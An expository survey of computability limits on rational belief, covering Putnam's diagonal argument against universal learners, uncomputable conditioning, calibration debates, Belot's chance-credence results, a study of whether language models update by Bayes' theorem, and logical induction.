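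Lopez-Wild's algorithm builds equally likely cases from the events themselves, so it doesn't need a coin. To halve an event, it splits the event into two pieces and a remainder, so that neither piece is more likely than the other piece and the remainder together. It then adds parts of the remainder to both pieces and repeats. Each round makes the remainder at most half as likely as before, so its probability approaches zero and the two pieces become equally likely in the limit. Repeatedly halving the halves produces 4, 8, 16 and more equally likely cases.

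The agent's ranking of events by likelihood must satisfy the usual axioms. It must cover all events without cycles, and joining disjoint events must preserve the order. If no event in an increasing sequence is more likely than B, their union must not be either. The agent must also be able to divide any event with positive likelihood into two events that each have positive likelihood. Computability requires that a program can list all the strict comparisons between basic events. The program doesn't have to confirm ties, which is reasonable because approximation can't confirm them either. Lopez-Wild proves that, under these conditions, exactly one probability measure fits the ranking, and that this measure is computable.

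This gives a definite meaning to the claim that an agent's beliefs are computable, even if the agent never uses numbers. But it assumes that the agent's comparisons are computable and cover infinitely many pairs of events. Twenty answers from a person narrow each credence only to a range. Lopez-Wild leaves open whether a similar condition on preferences would make both the probabilities and the utilities in Savage's theorem computable.

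### Conditionalising on an exact measurement

When the evidence is a finite string of bits, the new credence is a ratio of two computable probabilities, which a program can calculate as long as the divisor is positive. The ratio is usually undefined when the evidence is an exact real number, such as a length with endless decimals, because each exact value usually has probability zero. Mathematicians then define conditional probabilities by the averages they must give over ranges of values.

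Ackerman and colleagues describe a simple case where this goes wrong. A fair coin flip determines whether a number is picked at random from a list of all fractions between 0 and 1 or uniformly from the whole interval. A fraction almost certainly came from the list, and an irrational number came from the interval. But every finite string of digits is the start of both fractions and irrational numbers, so no program can determine which kind of number it is reading from the digits it has read so far.

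Their main result is a pair of quantities N and X that a program can sample together, although no program can calculate the probabilities for N given X. The sampler first picks a program from a standard list, taking program n with probability (4/5) · (1/5)^n for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. It then writes the binary digits of X one by one, running the chosen program for one more step before each digit. If the program stops at that step, the digit is 1 with probability 1/3 and 0 with probability 2/3. All other digits are fair coin tosses.

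Now suppose someone could calculate the probability of each N given the exact value x. They could choose a program m that certainly runs forever and calculate

5^(n − m) · P(N = n | X = x) / P(N = m | X = x).

The value is 1 if program n never stops. If the program stops, the value is 4/3 when the digit of x at that step is 0 and 2/3 when it is 1. Approximating the value to within 0.1 would therefore decide whether program n stops, which no program can do in general. The result holds even if the approximation only has to succeed for almost all x.

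The construction is less of a problem for an agent that reads X digit by digit. After k digits, the agent only needs to know what each program does in its first k steps, so its credences about N are computable at every stage. They approach the credences given the exact value of X, but no program can calculate how close they are, since a program that has run for a million steps may stop at the next one.

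Conditionalising is computable in most ordinary models. Ackerman and colleagues prove this for discrete observations and for observations with a suitable computable density. It also holds when a measurement contains an independent error with a bounded, computable density. The error obscures the later digits of the measured quantity X, so a program can calculate how much accuracy it loses by ignoring them. An agent with noisy instruments can therefore update in cases where exact measurements would make updating uncomputable.

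### De Finetti's theorem as an algorithm

An agent's credences about a sequence of coin tosses are exchangeable if they don't depend on the order of the tosses. By de Finetti's theorem, such an agent has the same credences as someone who assigns weights w to the possible values of an unknown chance θ. Freer and Roy (2009), in *Computable de Finetti measures*, prove that the agent's credences are computable exactly when w is.

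The usual proof takes θ to be the limit of the observed frequency. This gives no algorithm, because there may be no computable bound on how long the frequency takes to settle. Freer and Roy use averages instead. The agent's credence in k heads in a row is the average of θ^k under w. For the equal mixture of the 0.3 and 0.7 coins, the first three credences are 0.5, 0.29 and 0.185, so the average of θ(1 − θ) is 0.5 − 0.29 = 0.21. Since polynomials can approximate every continuous function of θ, a program can combine credences in this way to find the average of any computable continuous function, and these averages determine w. The program can't always find the exact weight of a single value such as 0.7.

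Freer and Roy's theorem also covers observations that are real numbers. Some values may have positive probability, and a program can't always tell whether such a value lies just inside or just outside an interval. Freer and Roy therefore choose the ends of the intervals at random, so that with probability 1 none of them falls on such a value.

One example is Pólya's urn. Suppose the urn starts with one red and one black ball, and someone returns each drawn ball along with another of the same colour. The draws then follow Laplace's rule, and the numbers of red and black balls match the two numbers that Schwarz's agent stores. The theorem gives a way to rewrite a program for the urn as one that picks θ once and then makes independent draws. This is useful for programmers because independent draws can run in parallel. For the dispute about chance, it means that if either way of describing the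 agent's beliefs is computable, so is the other.

Ackerman and colleagues add that Freer and Roy showed how to turn a sampler for an exchangeable sequence into a rule for updating w on observations. This works in many statistical models where no density exists. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes extending computable de Finetti measures to sequence prediction as an open research area. Its authors expect that mixtures of lower semicomputable semimeasures over sequences are also lower semicomputable, but have not proved it.

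### Testing language models against Bayes' theorem

A language model is a program that takes a text and returns a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives a computable measure over strings of tokens. Apart from rounding errors, this measure obeys the probability axioms by construction, but that doesn't show that the model has coherent credences about what the strings mean. For example, "A, then B" and "B, then A" are different strings, and the axioms for strings barely restrict how their probabilities compare.

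Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?*, tested this with models from five families. They used another model, GPT-4o, to write test material in ten categories, each with at least five competing classes, twenty pieces of evidence and three conversation histories. For a given history, they measured the probability of each class before and after the evidence, and the probability of the evidence after each class. By Bayes' theorem, the change in the log odds between two classes should equal the logarithm of the ratio of the evidence's probabilities after those classes. Imran and colleagues compared these two quantities in 6,460 cases.

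| Model family | Parameters (billions), smallest and largest listed | Correlation of actual with expected updates | Slope (1 is ideal) | Updates in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.61 | 0.477 and 0.595 | 0.351 and 0.329 | 64.4% and 67.9% |
| Pythia | 0.21 and 12.00 | 0.505 and 0.681 | 0.340 and 0.396 | 63.7% and 73.7% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 and 10.31 | 0.594 and 0.688 | 0.295 and 0.352 | 70.4% and 74.3% |
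| Llama 3 | 1.24 and 8.03 | 0.658 and 0.739 | 0.381 and 0.457 | 73.8% and 74.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 and 14.77 | 0.667 and 0.743 | 0.390 and 0.482 | 74.3% and 75.8% |

Larger models did better across the whole set, with the correlation in the third column rising with the logarithm of parameter count (r = 0.906). But every model changed its probabilities too little. If evidence is four times as probable under one class as under another, the odds should change by a factor of 4. With a slope of 0.482, they change by a factor of only about 2.

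The main measure is generous, because a model that always made half the required change would still have a perfect correlation. An earlier study by Fluri and colleagues (2023) measured errors instead and found GPT-4 no more consistent with Bayes' theorem than GPT-3.5. Imran and colleagues suspect that measuring errors penalises more confident models. Their own test found partial agreement with Bayes' theorem, but it covered only models with at most 15 billion parameters and no training after the initial stage. They also caution that the probability a model assigns to a phrase may not be a good measure of the belief that guides its actions.

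### Whether "ought implies can" makes computability a norm

Lopez-Wild thinks that results about computability should affect what we demand of rational agents, and he places his view between two others. As he reports the debate, the philosopher Jennifer Carr defends the study of ideal believers, who have no computational limits. She objects that theories of limited agents excuse some failings and not others merely by convention. For example, they usually excuse a limited memory but not a habit of misreading statistics. David Thorstad answers that the fixed features of an agent's mind can determine which failings to excuse. These features include the capacity of someone's working memory but not its present contents. Thorstad holds that agents are never rationally required to do what they can't, and that what is required of them varies with their abilities.

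Lopez-Wild wants a standard that doesn't vary, so he ignores speed, memory and noise and asks only whether any program could follow a proposed norm. He argues that if none could, no real agent has a duty to follow it. He also complains that under the ideal theory every human is irrational, so there is no interesting difference between a careful planner and someone who relies on tea leaves.

This argument provides a test for norms. It rules out a general duty to conditionalise on exact real numbers, but allows a duty to conditionalise on finite strings. It also rules out a duty to learn every computable pattern, since the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that no computable predictor can. The argument doesn't make computability itself a norm. If physical agents can do no more than Turing machines, their credences will be computable whatever they do, so a norm requiring computability would be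 redundant.

The test is also very lenient. Factoring a 2,000-digit number passes it, because a program could do so given enough time. Anyone who accepts that "ought" implies "can" has just as much reason to excuse people for failing at this, and then the standard depends on speed and memory after all, as Thorstad says. Carr's side also has a good reply, which is that an unattainable standard can still be used to compare attempts to reach it. If an uncomputable value is near 0.7, a credence of 0.69 approximates it better than 0.5 does, even if nobody has a duty to calculate it exactly.

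These arguments concern what a believer should do, so they don't apply to the environment. Sterkenburg cites the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that, as far as Schervish knows, nature is not subject to the computability restrictions that statisticians face. A believer's limits can justify using only computable prediction methods, but assuming that the true environment μ is also computable requires a claim about the physical world.

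## What no computable belief function can learn

Suppose an agent watches a sequence of bits printed by some program and predicts each bit from the earlier ones. It learns the sequence if its credence in the bit that comes next tends to 1. In 1963 Hilary Putnam proved that no computable belief function learns every computable sequence.

Putnam was arguing against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a single definition of how strongly any evidence supports any hypothesis. In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Sterkenburg reduces the argument to two conditions. An adequate definition should eventually detect any pattern that a program can produce, because Putnam thought that scientists' actual methods would. It should also be computable, since otherwise nobody could follow it as a method. Putnam proved that no definition meets both conditions.

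### The diagonal argument

Take any computable belief function P. The following program prints a sequence that P never learns:

1. Start with the empty string.
2. Calculate, to within 0.05, the probability that P gives to a 1 as the next bit.
3. Print 0 if the result is above 0.5, and print 1 otherwise.
4. Add the printed bit to the string and go back to step 2.

P never gives the printed bit a probability above 0.55, so its credence in the next bit can't tend to 1. The sequence is computable because P is. The margin of 0.05 is there because no program can always tell whether a probability is exactly 0.5. If a program can calculate all the probabilities exactly as fractions, it doesn't need the margin and can always print a bit whose probability is at most 0.5.

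Laplace's rule is such a case. After h 1s in n bits, it gives the next bit a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) of being 1. For the first bit this is 1/2, a tie, so the program prints 1. The probability then rises to 2/3, so the program prints 0, which restores the tie. The program therefore prints 101010..., an alternation like the one the rule failed on as a snow forecaster. The rule never predicts this simple pattern better than a coin toss. On the logarithmic score, it loses about 1,005 bits over the first 1,000 digits, while giving every digit a probability of one half would lose 1,000.

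If the missed pattern is added to the agent's hypotheses, the program prints a different pattern that the agent also misses. Suppose the agent divides its credence equally between Laplace's rule and the hypothesis that the sequence is 101010.... It then gives probability 0.75 to the first bit being 1, so the program prints 0. This refutes the new hypothesis, and the agent follows Laplace's rule from then on. The program prints 01101010..., which the agent never learns.

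Every computable sequence has some computable predictor that learns it, namely one that is certain of it from the start. According to Belot, a single computable predictor can learn all the sequences in a collection if and only if they belong to a list whose digits one program can calculate. For example, one program can list every sequence that eventually repeats. The predictor finds the first listed sequence that agrees with the data and predicts its next bit, making finitely many mistakes before it reaches the right one. But no program can list all the computable sequences, because the diagonal program would then print one that was missing from the list.

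Learning them all would require an uncomputable source of information, but Belot cites a result by Leonard Adleman and Manuel Blum that the task is strictly easier than the halting problem.

### Carnap's reply and Putnam's alternative

One of Putnam's examples was a law that the objects at prime-numbered positions are red. He argued that existing scientific methods could establish such a law, so an adequate reconstruction of those methods should too. Carnap answered that no physicist would take this law seriously, and was willing to consider only "laws of finite span", in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend on a fixed number of symbols just before it.

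Carnap's restriction avoids the contradiction, because a deterministic law of finite span produces a sequence that eventually repeats, and a computable predictor can learn every such sequence. Laplace's rule still fails on some of them, such as 101010..., where each bit depends only on the one before. But the restriction is an assumption about the world, and an agent that makes it can't find out from the data that the assumption is false.

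Putnam believed that another kind of method could do better. Scientists propose hypotheses from time to time, and the method accepts the earliest proposal that fits all the data so far. It will eventually accept any true computable hypothesis, provided that someone proposes it. Sterkenburg, building on earlier work by Kelly, Juhl and Glymour, objects that the method's success depends entirely on this proviso. Any program that generates the proposals leaves out some computable hypothesis. A Bayesian mixture also learns any true deterministic hypothesis in its class, so Bayesians can adopt the same proviso. Putnam's theorem therefore counts equally against both kinds of method.

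### The escape through semimeasures

A mixture that gives positive weight to every computable measure learns every computable sequence, but it isn't computable, because no program can list the computable measures. Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin found a larger class that a program can list.

A similar step in the theory of computable functions shows why this looks promising. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions on whole numbers that always return an answer, as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. The function g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would also be computable and always return an answer, but it would differ from each fₙ at n, so it would be missing from the list. (This is called a diagonal argument because g changes the diagonal entries in a table with one function per row.) The contradiction disappears if functions may fail to return an answer. Where fₙ(n) has no value, g(n) has none either,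 so g can be on the list, and a program can in fact list all these partial functions.

Lower semicomputable semimeasures, whose probabilities may leak away when a machine stops writing, play the role of the partial functions. A program can list them, and their mixture ξ is itself one of them. Since ξ contains each semimeasure ν with a positive weight w(ν), we have

ξ(x) ≥ w(ν) · ν(x) for every string x.

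On the logarithmic score, ξ therefore loses at most log₂(1/w(ν)) bits more than ν. If ν has a weight of 1/1,024, this limit is 10 bits, however long the string. By contrast, on the string 101010..., Laplace's rule loses at least one bit per two digits more than a predictor that is certain of the string, and on average about one bit per digit more.

The universal mixture thus seems to do almost as well as any method in a class that includes it. Sterkenburg compares this with Hans Reichenbach's argument that induction may fail, but will succeed if any method can.

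### Why the escape fails for prediction

To predict, an agent needs the conditional probability ξ(x1)/ξ(x), but a program can approximate the numerator and denominator only from below. If its lower bounds are 0.15 for ξ(x1) and 0.20 for ξ(x), its estimate is 0.75. If the second bound rises to 0.40, the estimate drops to 0.375, and if the first bound then rises to 0.35, the estimate rises to 0.875. The estimates converge, but nobody can tell how close they are to the limit or whether the next one will be higher or lower. Functions that a program can approximate in this way are called limit-computable.

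No program can approximate these predictions from below either. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter first proved this in 2015, and Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof based on Putnam's construction. Suppose there were such a program. We could use it to search for a number t such that, after t 1s in a row, the probability of another 1 is above 0.5. The search must succeed, because the mixture learns 111..., and an approximation from below eventually reveals any probability above 0.5. We then print t 1s and a 0, search for the next run of 1s that makes the probability of another 1 exceed 0.5, and so on. The resulting sequence is computable, but the mixture gives a 1 a probability above 0.5 just before every 0, so it doesn't learn the sequence. This contradicts the fact that it learns all computable sequences.

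If limit-computable predictors also count as methods, a universal method would have to match all of them, and no limit-computable predictor can. Someone who could solve the halting problem could calculate any limit-computable predictor and run the four steps of the diagonal program against it, which would give a sequence the predictor never learns. That sequence is limit-computable, so another limit-computable predictor could be certain of it from the start. Sterkenburg shows that the same thing happens at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy, the standard ranking of degrees of uncomputability.

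Limit-computability is also little help to someone who needs a prediction by tomorrow. They have to stop the approximation at some point. If a computable rule decides when, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's theorem applies to it. (Neth has turned this into a dilemma for defenders of Solomonoff prediction.)

### Calibration and the exchange of 1985

Calibration is a weaker requirement than learning, since a forecaster can be well calibrated without ever being sure of the next bit. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid proved that coherent forecasters are certain of their calibration, and he saw this as a threat to the theory of coherence. A forecaster that adjusts its forecasts to make up for past errors gives up coherence. It could avoid this conflict only if its prior were well calibrated on every possible sequence, and Dawid doubted that such a prior existed.

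*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) proves the claim in its title in one page. Suppose that when the forecast probability of rain is p, the actual chance of rain is f(p), where f(p) never equals p. For example, f could add 0.5 to forecasts below 0.5 and subtract 0.5 from all others. If the forecaster keeps giving rain a probability of 0.3, it will rain on 80 per cent of those days in the long run.

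In this construction the weather depends on one particular forecaster's predictions. Mark Schervish, commenting on Oakes, showed that a single sequence can defeat every computable forecaster, and that uncountably many sequences do so. He concluded that failure of calibration is "as much the normal state" as success. *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, by Belot, gives a strategy that can produce these sequences. The strategy goes through the computable forecasters in an order in which each comes up infinitely often. At each turn, it adds a snowy day whenever that forecaster gives snow a probability below 0.5 and a dry day otherwise, until the forecaster's average error is at least 0.25, either on the days with forecasts below 0.5 or on the others.

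Dawid replied that every computable Bayesian forecaster gives the set of these sequences probability zero. On the belief reading this reply is weak, because it shows only that the forecasters whose record is in question are confident they won't meet such a sequence. The reply is stronger on the sampling reading. If the weather comes from a process with computable chances μ, a forecaster who used μ would be computable and, with μ-probability 1, well calibrated. The process therefore has probability zero of producing one of Schervish's sequences. Only a process with uncomputable chances could produce one with positive probability, and Schervish's remark that nature need not share the statistician's computational limits is a reason not to rule out such processes.

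Dawid agreed with Putnam that there is no universal algorithm for induction, but he used computable forecasters to define objective probabilities. In *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (1985), he showed that any two series of forecasts that pass his calibration test must agree in the long run. He proposed treating the agreed values as the objective probabilities for the sequence being forecast, relative to the information the forecasters use. This method gives single events objective probabilities without repeated trials, but it gives none on Schervish's sequences, where every computable forecaster fails.

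Belot mentions results, starting with Foster and Vohra's of 1998, in which a forecaster that picks its forecasts at random can win some versions of the game against nature. It can't win if the weather may depend on the forecast it finally announces.

### Belot's Chance-Credence Principle

Putnam's theorem also causes trouble for people who accept both credences and chances. In "Unprincipled", Belot considers theories that reduce chances to patterns of events, and asks whether a computable prior can follow those chances as the Principal Principle demands. He uses a simple version of that principle. Let λ be a law of chance and Λ the set of worlds where it holds. A prior P satisfies the Chance-Credence Principle for a theory of chance if, for every law λ of the theory and every event A,

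P(A | Λ) = λ(A).

For example, a believer in basic frequentism who learns that exactly 70 per cent of all tosses land heads should treat the tosses as independent, each with a 0.7 chance of heads.

Belot tests the three theories compared earlier (super-determinism, basic frequentism and the toy Best System) and restricted versions of the first two. Under computable super-determinism, each computable sequence is its own law and all other worlds are lawless. Under computable frequentism, a coin's law counts as a law only if the chance of heads is a computable number.

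The conditional probability in the principle exists only if P(Λ) is positive. Different laws hold in different worlds, so the sets Λ don't overlap. At most ten of them can have a probability of 0.1 or more, at most a hundred can have 0.01 or more, and so on, so only countably many can have positive probability. Super-determinism and basic frequentism have uncountably many laws, so no prior, computable or not, can satisfy the principle for them.

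The remaining three theories have countably many laws, each of which gives probability 1 to the worlds where it holds. Belot proves that a prior satisfies the principle for such a theory exactly when, for every law λ, one can write

P = c · λ + ρ,

where c is a positive number and ρ is a remainder that gives Λ no probability. He calls λ a "nugget of truth" in the prior. Such priors are easy to define. One can list the laws in some order and give them weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

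No prior of this kind is computable. Computable super-determinism and the toy Best System have a law for each computable sequence S that makes S certain. As the agent observes S, the remainder ρ gives ever less probability to the string so far, while the weight c stays the same. The agent's credence in the next bit of S is therefore

(ρ(next string) + c) / (ρ(string so far) + c),

which tends to 1. A prior that satisfied the principle would learn every computable sequence, so by Putnam's theorem it can't be computable.

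The result is more surprising for computable frequentism, because Laplace's rule is computable and its predictions approach whatever frequency the data have. But Laplace's rule gives zero credence to each exact frequency, and the principle requires positive credence in every computable one. The binary digits of a computable frequency form a computable sequence, so Belot can use a theorem by Christopher Porter to turn any computable prior with the required credences into a computable measure on sequences of digits. This measure would give positive probability to every computable sequence and would therefore learn them all, which no computable measure can do.

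### Weaker forms of deference

The easiest way to weaken the principle is to exempt a prior from any law to which it gives zero credence. Belot rejects this because a prior that is certain the coin is fair would then count as basic frequentist, even though an agent with that prior would still give heads a probability of one half after a million heads in a row. He thinks an agent who defers to chance should also be able to learn what the chances are, and he considers two requirements that preserve this ability.

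Merging requires that, for every law λ, the agent's credences about all future events approach the chances with λ-probability 1. Weak merging requires this only for the next bit or, equivalently, for events any fixed number of bits ahead. Belot reaches the following results.

| Theory of chance | Chance-Credence Principle or merging, any prior | Weak merging, any prior | Chance-Credence Principle or merging, computable prior | Weak merging, computable prior |
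|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-determinism | no | no | no | no |
| Computable super-determinism | yes | yes | no | no |
| Basic frequentism | no | yes | no | yes |
| Computable frequentism | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Toy Best System | yes | yes | no | no |

Merging is no improvement on the original principle here. A prior merges with a law only if it gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the law, including the event that the law holds. Weak merging does not have this requirement, and Laplace's rule achieves weak merging for both kinds of frequentism.

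For a law that makes a sequence certain, however, weak merging is the same as learning the sequence. Putnam's theorem therefore rules out a computable prior for computable super-determinism and the toy Best System. For full super-determinism, even an uncomputable prior fails. After a predictor's last wrong guess, its guesses determine the rest of the sequence, so it can learn at most one sequence for each finite beginning. It can therefore learn only countably many sequences, but super-determinism has a law for every one of the uncountably many sequences.

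### Changing the theory, the principle or the norm

A believer in chance can accept fewer laws. Belot proves that a computable prior satisfies the full Chance-Credence Principle for a list of laws if one program can calculate them all, each law gives probability 1 to the set of worlds where it holds, and at least one law gives every finite string a positive probability. The prior is a mixture of the listed laws with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. One list that meets these conditions gives each repeating sequence its own law. If any other sequence has a frequency of heads that is a rational number strictly between 0 and 1, its law is that of a coin with that probability of heads.

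This suits the Best System account in one way, because it already prefers simple laws. But any particular cut-off is hard to justify. A program for the list needs only a few more lines of code to produce a sequence that the list omits, so that sequence can be almost as short to describe as the list itself. A limit on computing time fits the mathematics better, since a computable predictor can learn exactly those collections whose members can all be computed within some common bound on resources. It is unclear, though, why a law of nature should have to be computable within such a bound.

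Giving up the reduction of chance to events doesn't solve the problem by itself. Belot leaves other theories of chance aside, but he doesn't think they avoid it. Suppose an agent believes in propensities and, for each computable sequence, gives positive credence to a process that is certain to produce it. If the agent defers to the chances, it gives each of these sequences positive credence and learns them all, so its prior is uncomputable. Followers of de Finetti have no chances to defer to, so they escape Belot's argument, but Putnam's theorem still applies to their credences.

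Weakening deference works for frequentism but not yet for theories that also have deterministic laws. One possible extension is to mix Laplace's rule with a computable list of such laws, but the mixture may not keep the good properties of its parts. Daniil Ryabko and Hutter found a case where a prior weakly merges with a deterministic law but an equal mixture of that prior with another measure does not. Belot considers changing the probability axioms to allow priors that are only finitely additive, but finds that such a prior with a positive credence in each computable sequence would still have uncomputable credences in finite strings.

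The remaining reply is that norms of rationality may demand more than a finite agent can do. Belot finds this as unsatisfactory as requiring people to solve the halting problem, though he notes that John Earman disagrees. As a compromise, Belot suggests ranking priors by how many of a theory's laws they can follow, instead of dividing them into rational and irrational. For basic frequentism, the ranking under the original principle puts certainty in a fair coin above Laplace's rule, because the fair-coin prior follows one law and Laplace's rule follows none. The ranking is more plausible with weak merging, where Laplace's rule follows all the laws.

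If we rank computable predictors by which deterministic laws they can learn, there is always a better one. We can add a missing computable sequence to the list a predictor uses, and the new predictor will learn that sequence and everything the old one did. So an agent can't be at fault merely because there is some computable pattern it would never learn. A critic has to name the pattern and explain why the agent should have allowed for it.

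## Computable beliefs about mathematical statements

Putnam's theorem concerns predictions of what an agent will observe. A similar limit applies to programs in mathematics, where the agent needs to finish a calculation rather than make an observation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a computer whose program is known. Someone may be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss they didn't see, and they have to look at the coin to find out. They may also be unsure because they haven't worked out what the program does. If it prints whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, for example, they can find the answer by thinking alone.

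A reasoner with coherent credences cannot have the second kind of uncertainty. If A implies B, a coherent reasoner is at least as confident of B as of A. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7", so the reasoner must be at least as confident that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. In general, coherence requires probability 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence that contradicts one. This requirement, called logical omniscience, also follows from the Dutch book argument, because a bookmaker who has worked out the digit can take money with certainty from anyone who hasn't.

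The sampling reading offers little help in assigning a probability to the claim that a particular unknown digit of π is a 7. No random process produces the digits of π, so the chance that this digit is a 7 is either 0 or 1. If someone picks a position at random, there is a chance of getting a 7, but that chance comes from the picking. About a tenth of the known digits are 7s, but nobody has proved that this proportion tends to a tenth, and applying it to one digit requires a reason to group that digit with the others. A credence of 0.1 that a particular digit is a 7 therefore makes most sense on the belief reading, which has to give up full coherence to allow it.

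### Hacking's proposal

The philosopher Ian Hacking suggested how to do this in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967). The paper opens with a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The theory of personal probability would require this person to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

Hacking relaxed the axioms so that they depend on what the person knows. A statement is personally possible for someone if they don't know that it is false, and they have to be certain only of what holds in every case that is possible for them. Someone who knows A and knows that A implies B, but has never inferred B, needn't be certain of B. A bookmaker who has done more mathematics can still be sure of winning money from them, but this shows only that the bookmaker knows more.

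A person who knows that exactly one of the ten digits is correct must still give them credences that sum to 1. But the proposal allows this person to give 0.99 to 9 for no reason. Garrabrant and colleagues object that proposals of this kind relax coherence until someone proves an implication, but don't specify which credences to have before the proof.

### Theorems and refutable sentences

There is also a limit on how good a program's credences can be. Assume that Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, is consistent, and call a sentence refutable if the axioms prove its negation. Then no program that returns its credences as exact fractions can meet even the modest standard of giving every theorem a credence above 0.5 and every refutable sentence a credence below 0.5.

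Suppose one could. Someone could then write another program, D, that contains a copy of it and does the following:

1. Form the sentence "D prints 0".
2. Calculate the credence in this sentence.
3. Print 1 if the credence is above 0.5, and print 0 otherwise.

The program D can refer to itself because a program can reconstruct its own text. It stops after finitely many steps, so the axioms prove what it prints. If the credence in the sentence "D prints 0" is above 0.5, D prints 1 and the sentence is refutable. Otherwise, D prints 0 and the sentence is a theorem. Either way, the credence is on the wrong side of the threshold. Putnam's diagonal program uses the same method against predictions of the next bit. Logicians call the theorems and the refutable sentences computably inseparable.

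Computable credences can be above 1/2 for every theorem and below 1/2 for every refutable sentence. A search through all proofs can give a sentence a credence of 1/2 + 2^−n if it finds a proof at step n, 1/2 − 2^−n if it finds a refutation at step n, and 1/2 if it never finds either. A program can approximate these credences to within 2^−k by searching for k steps. But they are almost useless, since a theorem proved at step 1,000 gets a credence less than 10^−300 above 1/2. If theorems must get at least 0.6 and refutable sentences at most 0.4, D only needs to approximate the credence to within 0.05, and the argument rules out every computable assignment.

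### Trusting a speaker who lists theorems

In the forum post *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, Abram Demski uses inseparability to argue that when a speaker selects which facts to report, following standard Bayesian advice can require uncomputable beliefs, even if the speaker's next statement is easy to predict. The advice is to condition on the report as well as on the fact. In the Monty Hall problem, for example, a host who knows where the prize is opens a losing door, and the contestant should take into account how the host chose it.

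The argument concerns a listener with four properties:

- for any collection of statements that a program can list, the listener has a positive credence that the speaker will list exactly those;
- given that the speaker claims X, the listener is certain of X;
- the listener's credences in a statement and its negation never add up to more than 1;
- the listener's credences are computable.

Demski claims that no Bayesian listener can have all four properties, labels the claim "Theorem(/Conjecture)", and sketches a proof. Suppose the speaker states theorems of Peano arithmetic in the order in which some program lists them. The listener's credence that this will continue rises until it exceeds 0.6. Every theorem is on the list, so the listener then has a credence of at least 0.6 that the speaker will eventually state it. Since the listener trusts the speaker, its credence in the theorem must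 also be at least 0.6, and its credence in the negation at most 0.4, but no computable assignment of credences does this for all theorems.

Putnam's theorem doesn't rule out the first property, because the speaker can repeat "1 = 1" while a long calculation runs. Every list therefore has a slow version that a fast program can predict. Demski was less sure that the credence in one hypothesis would have to pass 0.5, because the listener might spread its credence over many orders of the same theorems. A commenter replied that at least one order must have positive credence if the hypotheses are programs, and Demski agreed. There are only countably many programs, and the credence in one that keeps matching the speaker tends to 1.

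Some commenters doubted that the difficulty had anything to do with filtered evidence. They have a point, because the credence that the speaker will *ever* claim a given sentence is uncomputable even if the speaker might be lying. But a listener that only predicts the next statement never has to calculate that credence. Trusting the speaker makes that credence a lower bound on the listener's credence in the sentence itself, which the listener is supposed to be able to calculate.

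One commenter suggested weakening the trust, so that the listener relies only on claims the speaker makes within, say, the next thousand steps. This can avoid the difficulty, but the listener then can't consider that the speaker might be perfectly honest. One could also deny that any source deserves complete trust. Demski answers that a positive credence in perfect honesty is enough to cause trouble, because the credences conditional on honesty would be uncomputable. But Demski admits having no strong argument against someone who rules out perfect honesty. Demski concludes that an agent with limited computing power should tolerate some inconsistency and work with hypotheses that cover only part of the world.

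### Prices and traders

Logical induction revises its credences in mathematical sentences from day to day, so no single assignment has to be right about every theorem. A trivial program could do this by giving every sentence a credence of 0 and raising it to 1 when a proof appears, but nobody would learn anything from it before the proof. Garrabrant and colleagues want credences that are reasonable before then.

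The reasoner receives proved theorems gradually. For example, on day n it might receive every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. It also publishes its credence in each sentence as a price between 0 and 1, at which anyone can buy or sell a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true.

A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell. It must do so in time polynomial in n, and the amounts must vary continuously with the prices. Let sᵢ(φ) be the number of shares of sentence φ that the trader buys on day i, with sales counted as negative, and let Pᵢ(φ) be the price. After day n, its net worth is

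Σ sᵢ(φ) · (W(φ) − Pᵢ(φ)),

summed over all sentences and all days up to n. W is an assignment of 1 (true) or 0 (false) to every sentence that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything proved so far. Usually many assignments remain possible, and each gives the trader a different net worth. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all remaining assignments, never fall below some fixed amount but rise without limit.

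Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at $0.50, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader risks losing at most $4.50 before then. From day 10 on, it is ahead by $0.50 on every share it has bought, so it exploits the market. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares of φ at $0.20 and ten of ψ at $0.30 cost $5 in total. Once the proof of "φ or ψ" arrives, the shares are worth at least $10 under every truth assignment that remains possible.

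A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. This condition is weaker than the ban on Dutch books because it protects the reasoner only against these traders, and still allows them limited gains.

### How the algorithm sets prices

The algorithm calculates prices at which traders can't gain much. With a single trader, it considers the rule

new price = max(0, min(1, price + shares demanded)),

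which raises the price of whatever the trader wants to buy and lowers the price of whatever it wants to sell. Because demand is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices stays the same under this rule. At those prices, the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't make a profit. For example, if a trader demands 0.7 − p shares at price p, the price settles at 0.7 and the trader does nothing. If it buys one share at any price, the price goes to 1.

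A trader's demand must vary continuously with price because of sentences such as "the price of this sentence is below $0.50". If a trader bought below $0.50 and sold at or above it, no price would be stable. If its demand instead falls smoothly to zero as the price approaches $0.50, then $0.50 is a stable price.

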